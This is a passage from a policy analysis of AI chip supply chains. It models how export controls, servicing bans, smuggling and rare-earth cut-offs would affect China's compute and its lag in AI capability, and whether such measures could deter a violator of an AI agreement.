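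A ban on servicing would work faster than a ban on new machines because it affects the capacity that China already has. If a fab cannot buy new machines, it carries on with its old ones. If it cannot repair the old ones, its output falls. With no new machines and no repairs, the number still working is roughly

working machines = N × e^(−f × t)

where N is the number at the start, f is how often a machine has a fault that the fab cannot fix, and t is the time in years. In the invented example below, a fab has 100 machines and would otherwise add 20 a year. Without outside help, each machine has one such fault every two years on average. Grey-market parts and independent engineers would let the fab fix half of these faults.

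| Time after the ban | No ban | No new machines | No new machines or servicing | The same, with grey-market repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 110 | 100 | 78 | 88 |
| 12 months | 120 | 100 | 61 | 78 |
| 24 months | 140 | 100 | 37 | 61 |

After a year, the fab has 20 fewer working machines under the ban on new machines than it would with no ban, and 59 fewer under the ban on both. The real rate of faults is uncertain, and a fab could take parts from one broken machine to repair others. Yield might also fall before machines stop, because a lithography machine that drifts by a few nanometres still runs but prints bad chips.

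YMTC went through something similar in October 2022, when new controls barred Americans from supporting it and engineers from its American suppliers left its plant. The company cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but it kept producing and later recovered. That suggests Chinese fabs would survive a servicing ban better than the table implies. But YMTC could still get help from Japanese and European suppliers. Several companies also make the kinds of tools it depends on most, whereas only ASML has full knowledge of its own immersion machines.

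The 150-day period could weaken the ban considerably. Samsung shipped China a large stockpile of HBM with only a month's notice of the 2024 controls. If Congress passed the MATCH Act at the end of December 2026 and the period began immediately, allies would have until about the end of May 2027, and Chinese fabs could buy spare parts until then. Some parts can be stored for years, but training and software updates are harder to stockpile, so the ban would still have some effect, though later and more gradually.

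A servicing ban can also be used only once at full strength. As long as ASML services the machines, Chinese fabs have less need to learn to do it themselves, and ASML's engineers can see how the fabs are using them. After a ban, the fabs would have to train their own engineers and find Chinese suppliers for parts, and much of what they learned would help China's lithography companies build new machines. A coalition would therefore have reason to hold the ban in reserve if it wanted to deter a future violation of an AI agreement, but to use it now if it wanted to reduce Chinese chip output in 2027.

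### AI agreements that rely on the chip supply chain

Proposals for AI agreements use the concentration of the supply chain in several ways. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, and because so few companies can make them. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having AI chips record evidence of what they train. Inspectors would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty adds sanctions on countries that break the rules or refuse to join.

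These uses depend on concentration for different lengths of time. Building recording functions into chips requires the cooperation of the companies that design and make them, and stops working for new chips once a country can make its own without those functions. China can already do this with Huawei's processors, so it would have to take part voluntarily. Inspecting fabs can continue for much longer. A fab with Chinese tools would not appear in ASML's delivery records, but it would still be a huge building that needs a lot of water and power.

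Sanctions work only while the target is short of chips. They could work for decades against a country with no chip industry, since even China has needed many years and enormous subsidies to get as far as it has. Leverage against China will weaken as China makes more memory and as Chinese lithography machines come into use, probably during the 2030s. If an agreement took effect in 2028, sanctions against China might be strong for only the first five to ten years.

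The limits in the treaty are also low compared with the number of chips that already exist. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second when training a model. To reach the proposed ban at 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, a violator would need

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290 processors

where 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days. Even if Huawei's processors did only half as much, fewer than 600 would be enough, and China could probably equip at least 500,000 with its own HBM in 2027. Withholding chips could therefore limit how far China exceeded the threshold, but could not keep it below. The treaty would have to rely on tracking existing chips and inspecting data centres for that.

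A coalition could slow substitution by making supply dependable for countries that comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency has done this for nuclear fuel with a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Member states can buy from it if their normal supply fails for political reasons, so they have less need to build their own enrichment plants. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee chips for permitted uses and specify which violations would end the guarantee. China would probably still want its own chip industry after the past few years. Countries that have not started one might accept the offer if they trusted the United States and its allies not to add new conditions later.

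## What a shortage costs in AI capability

A cut-off stops new AI chips from arriving, but a country can keep using the ones it already owns. A processor in a data centre needs electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts, and its owner can run it for years without the manufacturer. The day after a complete cut-off, the target's AI companies could therefore train and run the same models as the day before. They lose only future growth, but AI compute elsewhere grows so fast that a fixed stock of chips soon becomes small by comparison.

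### How fast the gap opens

The compute a country has installed changes from year to year by a simple rule:

next year's stock = surviving stock + new chips

Suppose two countries each start with a chip stock of 1, and 80% of any stock survives each year. One buys freely, and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. In the first year it loses 0.2 to faults and retirement and adds 1.7 in new chips. The other, the target, gets no chips from abroad and makes none at home.

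| Time since the cut-off | Free buyer's stock | Target's stock | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 0.89 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 0.80 | 3.1-fold |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 0.64 | 9.8-fold |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 0.51 | 31-fold |

Even if the target's chips never failed, the gap would be 2.5-fold after one year and just over sixfold after two.

The growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), which finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This rate is for sales rather than the installed stock, but if sales grow steadily for several years, the stock ends up growing at the same rate because the old chips become a negligible part of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of installed capacity over the past year at 2.6-fold,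 which is close to the growth rate of sales.

The survival rate is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact figures are disputed. If 80% of chips survive each year, half are gone after about three years. The result does not depend very much on this rate. The gap after one year would be 2.6-fold if 95% of the chips survived and 4.2-fold if only 60% did.

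In practice the gap would open a few months later than in the example, because a target usually has some chips it hasn't installed yet. The gap would probably be wider for running AI than for training it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, largely because newer chips are better at this work. A target that gets no newer chips would miss this improvement. If its capacity for agents fell by a fifth each year while everyone else's grew 4.6-fold, the gap would be almost sixfold after one year and 33-fold after two.

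### From compute to months of progress

A tenfold gap in compute does not make the target's models ten times worse. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and the target can use many of these methods on its old chips. The lag is easier to interpret than the gap. It is the time since the leader had what the target has now:

lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(c × a)

Here c is the leader's yearly growth in compute and a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that a is about 6, so a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to match last year's best model. With c at 2.5, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If the algorithmic gains reach both sides, one year of complete cut-off gives

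ln(3.125) / ln(15) = 1.14 / 2.71 = 0.42 years

or about five months. Each further year adds another five months, so the target would be ten months further behind after two years. If home production lets the target's stock grow 1.5-fold a year, the gap widens only 1.67-fold a year, and the target falls about two months further behind each year.

These lags are short relative to the large gaps in compute because algorithms account for about two thirds of the leader's progress in the formula (ln 6 / ln 15 = 66%), and the target gets all of that progress automatically. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress.

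Evidence from inside the leading companies suggests that algorithms may matter even more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute. If they overestimated every model by the same factor, the estimated gain of about sixfold a year would not change. If the error has grown over time, some of the progress they attributed to compute came from algorithms, and the true gain is larger.

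OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A lower loss can come from more compute, better data or better algorithms, so the finding does not give a new value for *a*. It does suggest that an estimate from 2025 is more likely to be too low than too high.

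If a is 20 instead of 6 and both sides benefit, one year of complete cut-off sets the target back three and a half months instead of five. The gap in compute is the same, but the leader needs less time to make the same progress.

### When algorithmic gains stay secret

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that both sides benefit equally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic therefore evidently believes that some of its methods have not spread.

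The table shows how many months further behind the target falls in each year of a cut-off if the leader's algorithms improve sixfold a year and the target's improve more slowly.

| Target's yearly algorithmic gain | No new chips | Stock grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (everything spreads) | 5 months | 2 months |
| Threefold | 8 months | 5 months |
| None | 13 months | 10 months |

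In the worst case, the target falls more than 12 months further behind each year, because its chips wear out and its methods don't improve. That is unrealistic for a country with good researchers. The middle row assumes partial secrecy, which is more plausible. In that case, hiding half of each year's improvement in methods can set a target back as much as restricting its chips.

Published research alone would improve the target's compute efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year. This is probably a low estimate of what a target could achieve, since the experiments used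 very little compute and left out everything after pretraining. The target's own researchers would also contribute, and its companies could train their models on the answers of better foreign models (distillation).

The target may also benefit less from methods it does know if it is limited to smaller training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in larger runs. In one of the article's hypothetical examples, a new model design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson expects the effect to be small over the few months between one measurement of progress and the next, but it could become substantial if the target is cut off for several years.

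Researchers also need compute to discover algorithms, because they have to test each idea. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and favours stricter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. A cut-off therefore slows the target through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. The five-month figure reflects only the smaller stock of chips, so it is closer to a lower limit for a complete cut-off.

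### China's compute in 2026

China offers a partial test because it has faced strict but leaky controls on AI chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, comparing chips by their theoretical speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents out of 22 million worldwide.

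A third is far more than the 6–10% that the Center for a New American Security's estimate implied for 2024, mainly because smuggling grew. By Epoch AI's estimate, 480,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, when smugglers were moving more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The total is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows whether investigators have found a tenth of the trade or most of it. Customs data suggest the trade is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

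China's own output is small by comparison with Nvidia's. Huawei's 1.5 million processors in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s, whereas Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's share is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's output, although it makes a quarter as many chips. The rule for the stock shows what this means for China's growth, if 80% of its 2 million H100-equivalents survive the year:

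| New chips in 2026 | Amount (million H100-equivalents) | Growth of China's stock | Months further behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with Chinese memory only | 0.5 | 1.05-fold | 4 |
| All of Huawei's output | 0.9 | 1.2-fold | 3 |
| The same, plus smuggling at the 2025 rate | 1.4 | 1.5-fold | 2 |
| The same, plus a million Nvidia H200s | 2.4 | 2-fold | 1 |

The last column assumes that everyone else's stock grows 2.5-fold and that algorithmic gains spread fully. The estimates leave out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, which would add to every row. The million H200s are an illustration, not an estimate of actual sales. If the United States sold three million, China would gain more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. For the next couple of years, then, the lag depends more on US export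 policy and smuggling than on Chinese chip production.

The figures for Huawei's chips somewhat overstate China's computing power, because Chinese software gets less performance out of them. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei processors, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can still use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

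None of these figures include the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese customers used only 5% of those, they would add 450,000 to the 2 million in China. A holder can cut off rented compute much faster than compute the target owns, because the data centre's owner only has to close the account. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* reports that the United States closed the offshore route in May 2026 by requiring licences for any buyer with a Chinese parent company. That claim was premature, because Chinese companies could still rent from foreign owners, and Washington needed the November rule on remote access to restrict those rentals.

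### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that China's best AI chips are, on paper, about four years behind Nvidia's, while CEIAS estimates about five. China's models are much closer to American ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the cyber skills that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead in general capability at several months or more.

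The formula gives a somewhat longer lag than the measured one. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that 7.2-fold gap corresponds to a lag of almost nine months. Comparing the largest sites gives a lag of a year, because Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Both comparisons are rough, because no developer uses a whole country's compute, and a developer may not use the country's largest site. But the measured lag is, if anything, shorter than compute alone would predict, so Chinese developers must be getting most of the algorithmic gains, whatever the source.

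Distillation and rented foreign chips probably explain part of this. Chinese developers may also be able to spend a larger share of their compute on research because they have fewer paying customers to serve. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The comparison also covers only cyber skills, and some Chinese companies no longer release their best models, so China's true frontier could be closer than GLM-5.3 suggests.

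Anthropic believes that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped distillation. The calculation makes that look possible. If China started six and a half months behind, its stock grew 1.2-fold a year, and its algorithms improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, it would fall about six months further behind each year and be 19 months behind after two years. If the controls stayed as leaky as in 2025 and algorithms kept spreading, the lag after two years would be only 11 months.

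Later in the decade the lag could start to shrink. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If China had 5 million installed at the end of 2029, adding even 12 million would more than triple its stock in one year, faster than the world's stock is growing now.

### How a rare-earth cut-off would reach AI

An AI processor contains hardly any rare earths, so a Chinese cut-off could only affect AI capability through the machines that make the processor or the equipment around it.

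Yttrium is probably the most exposed link. Chipmakers etch wafers with fluorine plasma, which also attacks the walls of the machine. A layer of yttrium oxide protects the walls and keeps particles from falling on the wafers. The layer wears away, so fabs have to replace or recoat the protected parts regularly. If they couldn't, they would first use the old parts for longer and accept lower yields, and eventually have to stop some machines. Yttrium oxide also protects the hot blades of gas turbines, which supply electricity to many data centres.

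Rare-earth magnets are the other main route by which a shortage can affect AI capability. They drive the stages that position the wafer in a lithography machine, as well as many of the robots and vacuum pumps in other chipmaking tools. Hard drives, which hold much of AI companies' training data, use small neodymium magnets to move the arm that reads the disk. Some of the fans, pumps and compressors that cool a data centre also have magnet motors.

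| Route | Shortage since 2025 | Likely delay before AI compute suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium-coated parts in fabs | Severe for yttrium, especially in Japan | 12 to 18 months |
| Magnets in new chipmaking tools | Carmakers ran short of magnets in 2025; no clear effect on tools | 20 to 30 months |
| Yttrium in gas turbines | Severe for yttrium; turbines were already scarce because of demand | 1 to 3 years |
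| Magnets in hard drives | Drives scarce, but mainly because of AI demand | 6 to 12 months |
| Magnets in cooling equipment | Little sign of one | A year or more, if at all |

The delays are rough estimates based on stocks and production times. If the makers of coated parts have six months' supply of yttrium, fabs have three months' supply of finished parts, and the parts already in the machines last another three, fabs would run short of parts after 12 months. Wafers already started would take about five months to become finished processors, so the supply of AI chips would begin to fall after 17 months. A shortage of magnets for new tools would take longer to affect chip supply. With six months' stock of magnets, six months to build the tool, nine to install and qualify it, and five to turn wafers into processors, the delay is 26 months.

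Only yttrium has become scarce enough since 2025 to threaten chipmaking directly, above all in Japan, which makes many of the world's chipmaking tools. No good public evidence yet shows that the shortage has stopped a fab. One reason may be that chipmakers can outbid almost anyone. If coating one machine's parts takes 2 kg of yttrium oxide, the oxide costs about $2,300 even at the October price outside China, less than the value of a single leading-edge wafer. Fabs would stop only if they couldn't buy yttrium at any price, and a government could keep them running for some time by taking yttrium from less urgent users.

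A magnet shortage would limit AI capability less through hard drives and cooling, because both have substitutes. Data centres can store data on flash memory at a higher cost, and cooling motors can use ferrite magnets or no magnets if they can be somewhat larger or less efficient. Hard drives also need little magnet material. At 15 grams per drive, 100 million drives a year would take 1,500 tonnes, about a tenth of what magnet factories outside China already make.

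The same rule for the stock can be used to estimate how much progress a shortage of new tools would delay. In the earlier example, the free buyer adds 1.7 units of new chips in the first year and would normally add 4.25 in the second. If a lack of tools held the second year's supply at 1.7, the stock would reach 3.7 instead of 6.25, setting the buyer back by about two months of progress. The actual setback should be smaller, because part of the yearly growth comes from better chip designs that need no additional tools, and because AI companies could buy wafers that would otherwise go into phones.

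China's rare-earth leverage over the United States therefore depends mostly on industries other than chipmaking. The carmakers' magnet shortage of 2025 helped China regain access to Nvidia's H20 chip within three months. Cutting off rare earths to American fabs would have taken more than a year to reduce US compute at all.

### Whether a cut-off works before a violation pays

All the lags so far compare a target with a rival that keeps going at full speed. Under an AI agreement, complying countries would slow down, so a violator under sanctions could pull ahead of them even while its stock of chips shrank. The table shows how much progress a violator would make in a year, measured in months of progress at the leader's pace before the agreement.

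| Violator's yearly algorithmic gain | Buys chips freely | Stock grows 1.5-fold | No new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| Threefold | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1.5-fold | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |

In every row, a complete cut-off slows the violator by about five months of progress a year but doesn't stop it. The lower rows are more realistic for a country acting alone, because companies elsewhere would no longer be making discoveries that it could copy. A cut-off combined with a halt to research elsewhere might be nearly enough to stop progress in a small country without a chip industry. China could expect four to seven months of progress a year if it kept its chip stock growing 1.5-fold.

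The chips a violator already owns are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents. If they ran at half the useful speed of real H100s, which allows for Huawei's weaker software, the site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 70 days:

10²⁶ / (81,000 × 2 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 71 days

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This is a hundred times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. By the formula, a hundredfold increase in compute is worth about 20 months of normal progress. In the same 70 days, even a complete cut-off would open a gap of only about 25% between the violator's stock and that of a free buyer. The violator would need further months to refine the model and put it to use, but the other countries would also need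 time to detect the run and agree on sanctions.

AI is probably making this worse. AP (2026) reports that, according to METR's assessment, Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. If better algorithms doubled the overall pace of progress, a violator with no new chips but full use of those algorithms would gain 19 months of progress a year, measured at the old pace, instead of 7. Its chips would wear out no faster than before. A compute shortage would slow the violator somewhat, since AI systems that do research also need chips, but the violator would start with all the chips it had on the day of the violation.

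A rare-earth cut-off in response to an American violation would take effect even more slowly. The United States could complete many such training runs in the 12 to 30 months before a shortage reduced its supply of AI chips. China would have to rely on the damage to carmakers and the defence industry to persuade the US government, which might accept that damage for a few months if it expected a decisive advantage from AI.

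Cut-offs are better suited to stopping a violator that needs to expand for years, for instance because its first model does not give it the advantage it wanted. Preventing the first large training run would still depend on tracking and inspecting existing chips.
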